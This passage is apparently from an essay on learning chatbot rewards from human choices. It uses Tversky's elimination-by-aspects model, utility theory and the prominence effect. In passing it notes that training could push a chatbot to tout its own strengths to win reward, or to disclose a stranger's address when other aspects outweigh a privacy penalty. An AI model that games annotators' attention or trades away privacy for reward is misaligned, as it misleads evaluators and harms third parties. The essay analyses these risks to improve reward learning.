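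A developer could fit an elimination model to the same aspects with little extra work. Findeis and colleagues already record which text each principle favours. The developer could give each principle a weight, draw one of the relevant principles with probability proportional to its weight, and choose the text it favours. This is Restle's formula with principles in place of aspects. Movva and colleagues' features could go into the likelihood for pairs with partial aspects. For menus of three or more answers, the developer would need to know which aspects each answer has by itself, but both methods describe only pairs.

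The existing data sets could also help show which rule fits better. The annotator picks B over C 67% of the time because the diagram weighs 2 and the reference weighs 1. Suppose we add a worked example to B and a summary to C, each with a weight of 9. In a weighted sum the additions cancel, so B still wins 67% of the time. Under elimination, B's share falls to 11/21, or 52%, because the annotator now usually draws one of the new aspects. So if annotators eliminate, their choices should be closer to 50/50 when two answers differ in many ways, even if the weighted sum of the differences stays the same. Shubatt and Yang's theory, in which people weigh everything but find complicated trade-offs hard, predicts something similar, so this pattern would be evidence against the weighted sum but wouldn't prove elimination.

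### Checking that the aspects are the annotators' own

Findeis and colleagues ran the only one of these checks in which the researchers knew the true answer. They made up small data sets from three principles each, such as preferring cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. With only 30 comparisons, the extracted principles often closely matched the real ones. But each principle had its own ten pairs, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work when annotators face several considerations at once.

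With human choices, Findeis and colleagues could check only the predictions. On the AlpacaEval data set, a language model's choices matched people's about as often with the extracted constitution as without it. This is weak evidence for the principles, because the model could already roughly predict what people like. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels and extracted new principles. The model's choices matched the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one. So the principles do carry information about the choices, but a weaker model given the same constitutions did no better than chance. Findeis and colleagues call the result a "lossy" compression of the data and say that it isn't unique. Görür and colleagues had the same problem with the celebrities, but here the aspects have readable names.

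Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of an ordinary neural reward model's improvement over guessing on the same data. Some of the Community Alignment annotators had also written reasons for their choices, which the method never used. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that the annotator's reason matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. A 33% match rate is high for irrelevant features, so the judge was probably lenient, but the difference is large. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions make sense to experts, but not that annotators used the features. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features correlate with choices and may not cause them.

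Other work on sparse features relies more heavily on the descriptions. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o describes each feature from texts that activate it, and features count as positive or negative depending on their correlation with human preferences. *SparseRM* looks up descriptions of the ten most prominent features for a test of truthfulness and counts four of them as directly about correctness. One of the four, "WRONG, untrue remarks", fits well, but another, about jokes and pranks, is connected much more loosely.

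Zhang and colleagues knew what their aspects meant because people had rated answers on them by name. They tested whether the scores stayed useful under optimisation. As they trained a chatbot to maximise the new score, its answers also improved according to a separate, larger reward model, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Several competing methods failed at least one version of this test. The result is a good reason to include the ratings in training, but it doesn't show whether annotators think about helpfulness and verbosity when they choose.

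Some reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing. These critiques name aspects, but they can be flawed even when the choice is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with ones written by people. It reports that, even for leading models, roughly 20–30% of correct choices came with critiques that made false claims or picked on trivial points and missed the main one. For one model with seven billion parameters, the figure was 44%. This hardly ever happened on maths problems, because bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number, whereas a guess between two answers is right half the time.

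Wang and colleagues also tested automatic ways to judge whether a critique was sound, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 correctly when asked directly, and 45 when it compared the main points with those of a human critique. They then rewarded models for matching both the human critiques and the human choices, and the models' choices became more accurate too. These critiques still don't show how their points combine, and the method treats the human critic's reasons as the standard, although people can be wrong about why they chose something.

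People can also name the features they care about as they choose. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses such statements in a simulated mushroom-foraging task, where the reward is a weighted sum of colour, shape and weight. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, the learner infers that its weight may not matter to them. That inference is less safe if people choose by elimination, because someone who rejects a mushroom for its colour may never have considered its weight, and might use weight first next time.

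The best way to check a proposed aspect is to change it in one of the options and ask the annotator to choose again. Suppose the developer thinks that the diagram is one of the annotator's aspects, and rewrites B without it. Under elimination, B's share against A should fall only from 48% to 43%. Against C it should fall from 67% to almost nothing, because C now has everything B has and a reference as well. If the diagram were instead one term in a weighted sum, removing it would change the log odds by the same amount in both comparisons. An edit that took B from 48% to 43% against A would leave it at about 62% against C. A few dozen choices between the edited B and C would be enough to distinguish these predictions.

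## Do choices made by elimination define a utility?

Once the developer has found the annotator's aspects and estimated their weights, they still need one number for each answer to train the chatbot. Economists call such a number a utility if people prefer the options with higher numbers. Since people don't always make the same choice, researchers often say that someone prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Tversky (1969) used this definition in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, and noted that for a finite list of options, a utility that ranks them in order of preference exists if and only if the preferences are transitive. Such a utility is called ordinal, because only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

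Training a chatbot usually takes more than a ranking of its possible answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes one round of training as multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give answers A, B and C, and β is 1. If the rewards are the answers' total weights of 12, 11 and 10, it would give A 67% of the time after one round. If the rewards are the logarithms of those weights, it would give A only 36% of the time, although both sets of rewards rank the answers the same way.

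The sizes of the rewards also matter when the chatbot can't fully control what it produces. Suppose one way of writing always produces B, and another produces A half the time and C half the time. With rewards of 12, 11 and 10 for A, B and C, the two are equally good on average. With the logarithms of those rewards, the first is slightly better (2.398 against an average of 2.394). With the squares, the second is better (an average of 122 against 121). If the chatbot could produce A every time without a penalty, the order of the rewards would be enough to determine the best choice.

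So training needs a cardinal utility, one in which the relative sizes of differences matter. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and the developer can offset a change of scale by adjusting β, but can't offset replacing the rewards with their logarithms.

### The order that total weight gives

Under elimination by aspects, the annotator chooses the answer whose aspects have more total weight more than half the time in any pair, so total weight is an ordinal utility.

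The annotator's choices fail the cycle test, but this doesn't rule out an ordinal utility. The test checks whether there are scores whose differences equal the log odds, and an ordinal utility doesn't have to meet that condition. So although Xing rejects every scalar score for the Chatbot Arena votes, the majorities may still follow a consistent order. A result by He and Natenzon shows that pairwise choices satisfy weak transitivity if and only if we can write them as an increasing function of a difference in utility divided by a positive number that can vary from pair to pair.

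The sizes of the totals are harder to find. The totals of 11 for B and 10 for C both include a weight of 9 for explaining their steps. If neither had that aspect, their totals would be 2 and 1, so B would have twice C's total instead of 10% more, but B would still win 2/3 of the time.

Comparisons with A narrow this down, but not to a single answer. Under the original weights, A's lead over B equals B's lead over C, so B is equal to a coin flip between A and C. The alternative weights that fitted all three pairs in the previous section give totals of 30, 28 and 25 for A, B and C. B's lead over C is then 1.5 times A's lead over B, and B is better than the coin flip, which averages 27.5.

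We can work out how far the leads could differ. Write x for A's lead over B in total weight, and y for B's lead over C. The total-weight formula makes the unshared weight 23x for A and B, 3y for B and C, and 11(x + y) for A and C. None of these can exceed the sum of the other two, so

11(x + y) ≤ 23x + 3y, which gives y ≤ 1.5x

23x ≤ 3y + 11(x + y), which gives y ≥ 0.86x

Choices made by elimination therefore give some information about sizes. In Xing's model, even without defaults, the same choices were consistent with any ratio between the two leads, because attention could vary freely from pair to pair. The bounds from elimination depend on Restle's formula, however. If the developer doesn't assume a particular formula, He and Natenzon's result implies that the choices reveal only the order of the utilities.

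Choices from the full menu would help to separate the two sets of weights, but even if we knew the weights exactly, we wouldn't know whether total weight is the right cardinal utility. If no two options share an aspect, elimination is the same as Boltzmann rationality with log W as the reward. A learner that treats W as the utility and one that treats log W as the utility then predict the same choices from every menu, so more choices between sure answers can't settle their disagreement about the coin flip.

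Boltzmann learners have a similar problem with the zero point. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many rewards fit a set of preferences equally well unless the reward of one reference action is known. This ambiguity is harmless if it shifts all the rewards by the same amount. Under elimination, the unknown part may include the weight of an aspect that every answer so far has had, such as politeness. That weight matters if training leads the chatbot to produce a rude answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns more generally that comparisons identify reward differences only for the kinds of options that people compared.

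### A different ranking on each occasion

Elimination by aspects is also a random utility model. Kohli and Jedidi explain what this requires: a probability for every ranking of the options, such that the chance of choosing an option is the total probability of the rankings that put it first. For the annotator, the rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
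| A, B, C | 0.33 |
| A, C, B | 0.17 |
| B, A, C | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.29 |
| C, A, B | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | 0.14 |

This is much more detailed than a single order. But averaging over the rankings doesn't give a cardinal utility, because a ranking contains no information about how far apart its members are.

Suppose a simpler person ranks the answers A, B, C on half of all occasions and C, B, A on the other half. If the best answer on each occasion scores 1 and the worst scores 0, A and C both average 0.5. B is always in the middle, so it has the highest average if the middle answer scores 0.6 and the lowest if it scores 0.4. The person's choices are the same either way, because on each occasion they take the available answer that ranks highest.

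The annotator's choices leave the same question open. If the middle answer is always worth s, A's average is 0.50 + 0.07s and B's is 0.33 + 0.48s, so B's average is higher when s is above about 0.41. The Borda rule, which Bradley-Terry follows when all pairs are equally common, is equivalent to setting s to 0.5, so it ranks B first.

Kohli and Jedidi's random utilities don't help define a utility. They give an option 1/2 if it has the first aspect on the annotator's list, plus 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. Averaged over all the orders of aspects, they come to 0.36 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.43 for C, so A comes last although it has the most total weight and wins both of its pairwise contests. If we use 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 instead, the choices are the same on every occasion, but the averages become 0.054, 0.052 and 0.047, and A comes first.

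A developer could avoid utilities and train the chatbot to give the answer that people pick most often, but which answer that is depends on the other answers they are offered. In Kohli and Jedidi's version of the record example, the first Beethoven recording outsells the Debussy until the shop stocks a second Beethoven recording.

Random utility models in general don't guarantee even an ordering of the options. In Condorcet's example, which He and Natenzon use, three consistent rankings are equally likely and the majorities form a cycle, as they did earlier for three people who disagreed. A single person who eliminates by aspects never produces such a cycle, but a team can if its members have different weights. The pooled choices of several annotators may therefore have no ordinal utility, even if each annotator's choices do.

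### When the order of aspects never changes

A person who always uses the same aspects in the same order follows a fixed lexicographic rule, which a weighted sum can reproduce if each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it. Suppose an editor judges answers first on correctness, then on politeness, then on brevity. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, a correct answer that is rude and long scores 0.5, and an incorrect one that is polite and short scores 0.375.

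So this editor's utility looks just like an ordinary reward, with a fixed value for each aspect. But Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading those values as measures of worth. Weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 would rank the answers the same way, and the difference between the two sets of weights matters as soon as there is risk.

Suppose the developer can make every answer polite, but doing so lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. With weights of 1/2 on correctness and 1/4 on politeness, utility falls by 0.05 and rises by 0.25, so training would favor the change. With weights of 1 and 0.01, utility falls by 0.1 and rises by 0.01, so training would not favor it. The editor's choices between finished answers are consistent with both pairs of weights.

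Standard fitting methods don't find sensible weights by default. Kohli and Jedidi simulated lexicographic choices with some errors and fitted them with a method that assumes people trade attributes off against each other. Most of the fitted models gave weight to only one attribute, and none gave weight to more than two. Numerical precision is also a limit, since ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only 24 binary digits. A reward that halves the weight from one aspect to the next can therefore represent only about 24 aspects exactly.

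A utility may not exist when attributes are continuous. Kohli and Jedidi cite Debreu's 1954 result that no real-valued utility represents lexicographic preferences over two or more real-valued attributes. A version of this problem arises if the editor always prefers the answer that is more likely to be correct, however small the difference, and considers politeness only when the probabilities are equal.

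If this editor had a utility, then for each probability p it would give the polite answer a higher number than the rude one, leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different values of p can't overlap, because both answers at the higher probability must have higher numbers than both answers at the lower one. Each gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each p would have a fraction that no other p shares. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the utility can't exist.

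Expected reward therefore can't reproduce the editor's refusal to trade. If politeness is worth any positive amount, a small enough loss in the chance of being correct will be worth accepting for it. If the developer rounds probabilities to whole percentages, leaving only 101 possible values, expected reward can reproduce the refusal, provided politeness is worth less than one percentage point of correctness.

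Cutoffs create the opposite problem by making too few distinctions. If the only aspect that concerns length is "under 200 words", answers of 50 and 199 words get the same score, as do answers of 201 and 2,000. A chatbot therefore gains nothing by cutting its answers from 2,000 words to 1,000. The annotator may prefer the shorter of two long answers, but choices made with this cutoff won't show it. More cutoffs would give a finer scale, but the size of each step would again be only as meaningful as total weight.

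### Screening rules that produce cycles

All the rules so far assign each option a place in some order, at least on a single occasion, but other kinds of screening don't. Tversky's 1969 paper studies one such rule, the lexicographic semiorder, in which people turn to the next attribute when the difference on the most important one is too small to matter, as they do in Hüyük and colleagues' model. In his example, an employer prefers the applicant with the higher IQ unless the difference is three points or less, and then prefers the more experienced one. Preferences among three applicants can then form a cycle, as they did among the three treatments.

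To test whether people do this, Tversky made five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Each gamble's card showed the chance as a black sector of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to pick the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, and the better chance between gambles far apart in the list.

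Eight students chose between every pair of options 20 times over five weeks. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. Six students' majority preferences violated weak transitivity, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant. No aspect weights in elimination by aspects can reproduce such cycles.

Tversky looked for people and gambles that would produce choices that form cycles. He chose the eight participants from 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that their choices might be intransitive. When he tested 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart. So the experiment shows that some people's choices can form cycles, but it doesn't show that this is common.

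He found similar results with college applicants, using profiles fitted to each student's own threshold. 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected if the students had transitive preferences but sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the students noticed the cycles in their choices. When shown the evidence, one student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but thought the rule was a reasonable way to choose.

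Regenwetter and Dana dispute the usual reading of such experiments, reporting that the data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences. As Condorcet's example shows, a person can have a consistent ranking on each occasion and still produce a cycle because the ranking changes between occasions.

The student with the five-gamble cycle, for example, picked a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%. A single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so in any mixture of rankings the three percentages can add up to at most 200. The student's add up to 215, but with only 20 choices per pair, that excess is less than one standard error, so this check doesn't rule out a changing ranking. Either way, the developer can't get an ordinal utility from the majority choices. If the ranking does change, though,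 the student still has an order to satisfy at each choice.

People who consider every attribute can also choose in cycles. Tversky considered a person who compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage and adds these up. Suppose answers X, Y and Z score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) for correctness, clarity and tone, and the person squares each difference, so large differences count disproportionately. X is one point worse than Y on two qualities and two points better on the third, so it wins by 4 to 2. By the same calculation, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this kind of comparison is always transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference.

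This matters for the pairwise likelihood proposed earlier, which lets an answer have an aspect to some degree. Total weight orders the answers because this likelihood adds up weighted differences without squaring them. If a developer let the network learn a curved function of each difference, the likelihood might fit the choices better but could produce cycles. For example, with the squared differences above, X would beat Y, Y would beat Z and Z would beat X, each with probability 2/3.

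In 2007 the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti described a broader family of rules called sequentially rationalizable choice. A person applies criteria in a fixed order, at each step discarding any option that another remaining option beats on that criterion. Suppose a traveller drops any hotel that costs over $50 more than another, then picks the best-rated of the rest. Three hotels cost $100, $140 and $180, and their ratings rise with price. The traveller picks the $140 hotel over the $100 one and the $180 hotel over the $140 one, but the $100 hotel over the $180 one.

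An aspect such as "under $150" never causes this cycle, because a hotel passes or fails it regardless of what else is on offer, whereas whether a hotel costs $50 more than another depends on the other hotel. Even a small change to elimination by aspects can break the order. Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, which draws only one attribute, can also violate weak transitivity, as He and Natenzon point out.

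*A Theory of Choice by Elimination* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2007) shows that discarding options by comparison doesn't have to produce cycles. In its model, an option is acceptable unless a comparable option eliminates it. Which options count as comparable may depend on the menu, but the relation "can eliminate" works like a fixed ranking, with ties allowed. If x can eliminate y and y can eliminate z, then z can't eliminate x. The traveller breaks this rule, because the $100 hotel eliminates the $180 one, the $180 one eliminates the $140 one, and the $140 one eliminates the $100 one.

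Their model still allows some surprising choices. Suppose a diner accepts any wine that costs at least the median price on the menu. If the menu has an expensive, a moderate and a cheap wine, the diner accepts either the expensive or the moderate one. If the restaurant runs out of the cheap wine, the diner accepts only the expensive one. No single preference order fits both menus, since the diner seems indifferent between the two more expensive wines on the first menu but seems to prefer the expensive one on the second.

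Masatlioglu and Nakajima prove that their model describes exactly the choices in which every menu has at least one acceptable option that stays acceptable in any smaller menu that includes it. This condition also protects the person from a money pump, in which a trader charges them a little for each of a series of swaps that leads back to where they started. A reward learner can use the model's ranking to number the options. The option with the highest number on any menu is then always acceptable, because nothing there can eliminate it. But the numbers only give an order, so they aren't enough for the developer to compare a sure answer with a gamble.

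### Fitting one reward anyway

Developers will often fit a single reward even when no reward matches the choices exactly. Dong and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. The first arises when the network's representation merges answers that people distinguish. The second arises when no single score per answer can match the preferences that the representation preserves. They developed the theory for annotators who disagree, but the division depends only on the choice probabilities, so it also applies to a single annotator who chooses by elimination.

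Suppose the network can't detect diagrams or references, so it gives B and C the same score. A beats this merged answer about 53% of the time, and the shared score reproduces that rate exactly. All the error comes from the merging, mostly because the network predicts an even split between B and C. The loss is about 0.028 bits per comparison, four times the 0.007 bits lost by the best Bradley-Terry scores when the network can distinguish the answers. Yet the merged scores rank A first, as the majorities do, while the better-fitting scores rank B first. The fit is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward ranks the best answer correctly.

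Dong and colleagues ran experiments on simulated choices and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the first kind of error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also give two lower limits on the second kind of error. One depends on how often majorities form cycles, so it would be zero for our annotator, whose majorities never do. The other uses the sum of log odds around each loop and is positive here. A developer who looks only for majority cycles would miss the misfit that elimination causes.

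Neither kind of error measures whether the sizes of the rewards are right. To check that, the developer has to ask for something other than a choice between two sure answers, such as how strongly the annotator prefers one to the other. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons of this kind can determine the reward up to a constant factor on the trajectories compared, provided that the model can represent the true reward. This assumes that people can report the strength of their preferences on a consistent scale, but an annotator who chooses by discarding answers may never have considered how strong their preferences are.

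Annotators can also do matching, where they adjust one option until it seems as good as the other. For instance, they might say how much shorter an answer would have to be to make up for a missing diagram. Kohli and Jedidi cite a 1988 study by Tversky and others in which people made choices and matches about public policies, job applicants and benefit plans. The choices were more lexicographic than the matches, even though each option had only two attributes. Matching gives the trade-offs that training needs, but these may differ from the trade-offs behind the annotator's choices.

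Economists more often measure utility with lotteries. The developer offers the annotator a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and varies p until the annotator is indifferent. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, B is worth p. This would settle whether the middle answer in the two-ranking example is worth 0.4 or 0.6, but only if the annotator values lotteries by their expected reward. Someone who chooses by elimination might discard any option that carries a risk of C, and Tversky's students made cyclic choices among simple gambles. So the developer should check each number with a second question. If B is worth 0.6, a coin flip between A and B is worth 0.8, so the annotator should be indifferent between it and an 80% chance of A with C otherwise.

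## Do aspect weights show what people value or what they notice?

In Tversky's model, an aspect's weight only sets the chance that a person uses that aspect next. People often think first of what matters most to them, but also of whatever catches their eye, so a weight doesn't necessarily measure how much the annotator cares about the aspect. The annotator picks the option with more total weight more often, but that option may not be better for them.

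Suppose an annotator compares two chatbot answers that differ only in formatting and correctness. One has neat headings but is wrong, while the other is correct but comes as a single block of text. "Well formatted" has weight 8 and "correct" has weight 4, so two times in three the annotator thinks of formatting first and discards the block of text without checking whether it is correct.

We can write each weight as a product, w = v × a, where v is how much the annotator values the aspect and a is how readily it comes to mind. The choice probabilities depend only on w, so any values of v and a with the same product give the same probabilities.

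| What drives the weights | Value of formatting, correctness | Readiness to come to mind | Weights | Answer the annotator values more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 8, 4 | 1, 1 | 8, 4 | The neat one |
| Attention alone | 1, 1 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | Neither |
| Both | 1, 4 | 8, 1 | 8, 4 | The correct one |

Larger menus don't help distinguish what people value from what they notice, because the recursion for any menu uses the same products. A developer who trains a chatbot on total weight will get neat, wrong answers in all three cases, including the one where the annotator thinks correctness is four times as valuable. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type win votes on LMArena, which could likewise mean either that voters value these features or that they notice them.

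Attention responds to things other than value. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), in *Salience*, review psychological evidence that people notice what contrasts with its surroundings, what surprises them and what is prominent, and that this can distract them from the qualities relevant to their goals. A developer could test for this by varying the contrast between answers. If one block of text among eight neat answers doubled the weight of formatting, the neat answer's share against the correct one would rise from 67% to 80%. The value of good formatting presumably doesn't depend on how many other answers have it, so this rise would point to attention. It would also mean that the weights change from menu to menu, which Tversky's model doesn't allow.

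### How elimination discards the better option

Tversky raised the problem in the closing discussion of his 1972 paper. Elimination is easy to carry out and to justify to other people, but it doesn't guarantee that the options a person keeps are better than the ones they discard. His example is a television commercial for a school of computer programming. The announcer sets out about two dozen eggs and a walnut to represent the schools in the area, then asks questions such as how many of them have a certain facility or help their students find jobs. After each question he removes some eggs, until all that is left is the walnut, which has the advertiser's name inside.

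An advertiser can do this for almost any school, however bad. If the commercial's questions cover only features the school has, the school always survives, and it is the only survivor unless a rival has all of those features too.

Companies also choose which rivals to mention in their advertising. Hauser describes how Pitney-Bowes compared its copiers with those of Savin and Xerox, Savin compared its own with those of Xerox, and Xerox used advertising to discourage such comparisons. If such advertising works, the resulting choices partly reflect what the companies wanted customers to think about. Training could likewise push a chatbot to open its answers by announcing their strengths, since those answers may earn more reward than equally good ones that don't.

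### The prominence effect

A person's trade-offs can also depend on how we ask about them. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, a reprint of their 1988 paper), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with matching. One of their problems concerned road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. A safety programme would reduce them to 500 for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million.

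About two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures except for that programme's $55 million cost, and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally good. Fewer than one in ten gave a figure above $55 million, so the rest implied that the programme wasn't worth its price.

The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Someone who chooses it seems to value a life at more than that, while someone who fills in $30 million seems to value one at about $257,000. A learner given only choices would therefore infer a higher value of life than one given only matches. Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. They suggest that choosing encourages people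 to use a qualitative argument, such as "lives matter more than money", while matching makes them work out how much more lives matter.

The effect also appears with some of the questions a developer might ask instead. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people judged pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when choosing or saying how strongly they preferred one option than when matching the options or giving their monetary equivalents. Ratings fell in between. So asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer may give the developer reward sizes but keep the extra emphasis on the prominent attribute.

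This doesn't make matching the correct measure. People who have to answer in dollars may pay too much attention to dollars. In the road example, the prominent attribute is human life, so some people may have picked the expensive programme because they think it's wrong to put a price on lives. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* that health trumps cost when people choose between treatments. Such choices could reflect people's values or misrepresent them.

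### Limits that people refuse to trade

Tan and colleagues argue that people can't always weigh their values against each other, although a reward function with one number per answer assumes that they can. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at the risk of severe poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good either, which Tan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

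One sign of a gap is that a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. If the two countries were equal, an extra $100 a year in one of them should decide it. Elimination by aspects produces this pattern in Tversky's example of a traveller choosing between Rome and Paris with a small cash bonus. The randomness in the model might therefore represent an unresolved conflict between values as well as shifts in attention. A learner that treats every 50/50 split as a tie in reward would miss this conflict.

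Other screens reflect duties. An annotator may reject any answer that gives out a stranger's home address, however helpful it is, because they think nobody should do that. A weighted sum treats this rejection as a penalty, so a chatbot that maximizes the sum will give out the address whenever the answer scores high enough on other aspects to outweigh the penalty.

Ordinary elimination by aspects doesn't represent a duty properly either. If "protects privacy" has weight 90 and the aspects unique to the answer with the address have weight 10, the annotator still picks that answer one time in ten. Someone with a firm duty to protect privacy would pick it only by mistake. We could model that person with an aspect that is always considered first, but the same kind of model would fit an annotator who always looks at formatting first out of habit.

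Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, give tests that use choice data to detect the two-criterion version of their sequential rule, in which a person applies two criteria in a fixed order. A traveller who first drops expensive hotels might pass these tests, but that wouldn't show whether they can't afford those hotels or just wanted a quick way to shorten the list.

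### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a general argument for why this is hard. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Very different pairs can produce the same actions.

For example, suppose a person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1, and tea is worth one point more to them than coffee. They pick tea 73% of the time. Now suppose tea is worth one point less and β is −1, so they tend to pick whatever they like less. They still pick tea 73% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. A third explanation is that the person has no preferences, and their planner outputs tea 73% of the time.

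A preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably rule out the strange ones, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a description, and a planner that ignores rewards may be simpler than a realistic account of human psychology. As Tan and colleagues summarise the result, such a preference can't separate the plausible explanations from equivalent ones in which people act against their own preferences. Xing's proof that suitable defaults can reconcile any rewards with the same choices shows a narrower version of the problem.

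The annotator who discards blocks of text may value formatting, or may value correctness and use formatting as a rough guide to it. They may also prefer blocks of text and systematically choose against that preference. We dismiss the last explanation only because of what we already know about people.

Tan and colleagues reply that a learner can use some of this knowledge. They propose assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. People should then take shortcuts where thinking through a choice would require a lot of time or computation, and the learner can test this prediction.

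For instance, suppose 80% of neat answers and 60% of blocks of text are correct, independently of each other, and checking an answer takes five minutes. An annotator who picks the neat answer without checking will be right 80% of the time. If they check it and switch to the other answer if it's wrong, they will be right 92% of the time. The check adds 12 percentage points, so it's worthwhile only if a correct choice is worth more than about 42 minutes of their time. If only 60% of neat answers were correct, checking would raise their accuracy from 60% to 84%, and would be worthwhile if a correct choice were worth more than about 21 minutes to them.

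A developer could therefore make formatting a less reliable guide to correctness, let annotators discover this, and see whether they start checking answers. Someone who would spend up to 30 minutes to get a correct answer should start checking, whereas someone who cares only about formatting should carry on as before. This test distinguishes the two explanations if annotators sensibly weigh the time checking takes against its benefit. An annotator who keeps relying on formatting out of habit would look like one who cares only about formatting.

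Tan and colleagues say only that their assumption may avoid the problem. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that behaviour isn't enough without an assumption about how people think, because Tan and colleagues add such an assumption. I think the reply is still useful, because a weak assumption about human competence excludes explanations in which people reject what they love, and those explanations have little practical interest.

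Tan and colleagues' other reply is to model people's reasons as well as their choices. In their three-stage account, a person evaluates the options on separate values, then combines those evaluations as far as possible, and finally decides what to do. The second stage may put some values ahead of others or set limits on them, so a duty belongs there, while a time-saving shortcut belongs in the third. They accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about these stages, and suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful". Such a model would probably predict that people want formatting because it makes text easier to read. That could be wrong about a particular annotator, such as someone who uses a screen reader and may find an answer without headings nearly useless.

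### Three ways to separate value from attention

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a way to infer what people noticed from what they chose. They assume that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options the person notices. If removing option y changes the person's choice from x to something else, the person must have noticed y, and so must have preferred x to y.

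Suppose an annotator reads only the top two answers on a page. Shown three answers, they pick the second. When the developer removes the first, the annotator reads the second and third and picks the third. The learner can infer that the annotator noticed the first answer and liked the second better, but not that they prefer the third to the second, because the choices don't show whether they read the second answer when they picked the third.

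We learn nothing from the method about the annotator who always discards blocks of text. That screen satisfies the assumption, since removing a discarded block doesn't affect which neat answers remain. But removing the block never changes the choice either, so the learner can't infer that the annotator noticed it. Matias Cattaneo and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 to people whose choices vary. In their version, the learner infers a preference for x over y when removing y makes people choose x less often, which never happens under elimination by aspects. The assumption can also fail. An annotator might read every answer when there are nine but give up after two when there are ten, so removing an unread answer would change what they read.

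Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) tried to judge welfare without a theory of attention. They count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any observed condition. If the person's choices conflict, this rule doesn't rank the two options.

Under elimination by aspects, this relation ranks very few pairs of options. If y has any aspect that x lacks, a person will sometimes choose y, so the relation ranks x above y only when x has every aspect that y has and at least one more. It ranks answer B above a copy of B without the diagram, but doesn't rank A against B. These rankings are safe whether weights measure value or attention, but they give a developer very little to train a chatbot on.

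Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to leave out choices that other evidence shows to be mistakes, which can make the relation more complete. Suppose the annotator picks the neat, wrong answer when the formatting is visible, but the correct one when the developer displays both as plain text. The relation no longer ranks the two answers, unless the developer decides that one of the displays misleads people and leaves out the choices made with it. Treating the two displays as the same pair of answers also assumes that formatting isn't part of what makes an answer good, but the developer wanted to find out whether it is.

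The most direct approach is to ask people to reconsider after pointing out, for example, that the answer they chose contains an error and the one they rejected doesn't. Being asked to reconsider may itself suggest a mistake, so the developer should also ask some annotators to reconsider without telling them anything new. If 30% of the informed annotators change their minds and 10% of the others do, the information accounts for about 20 of those 30 percentage points.

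This assumes that people judge better after reflection and aren't just giving the answer they think the developer wants. Tan and colleagues similarly propose giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. But reflection doesn't always produce a clear answer. For example, one of Tversky's students admitted a mistake while still defending the rule behind it.

### Treating a screen as a cost, a constraint or a shortcut

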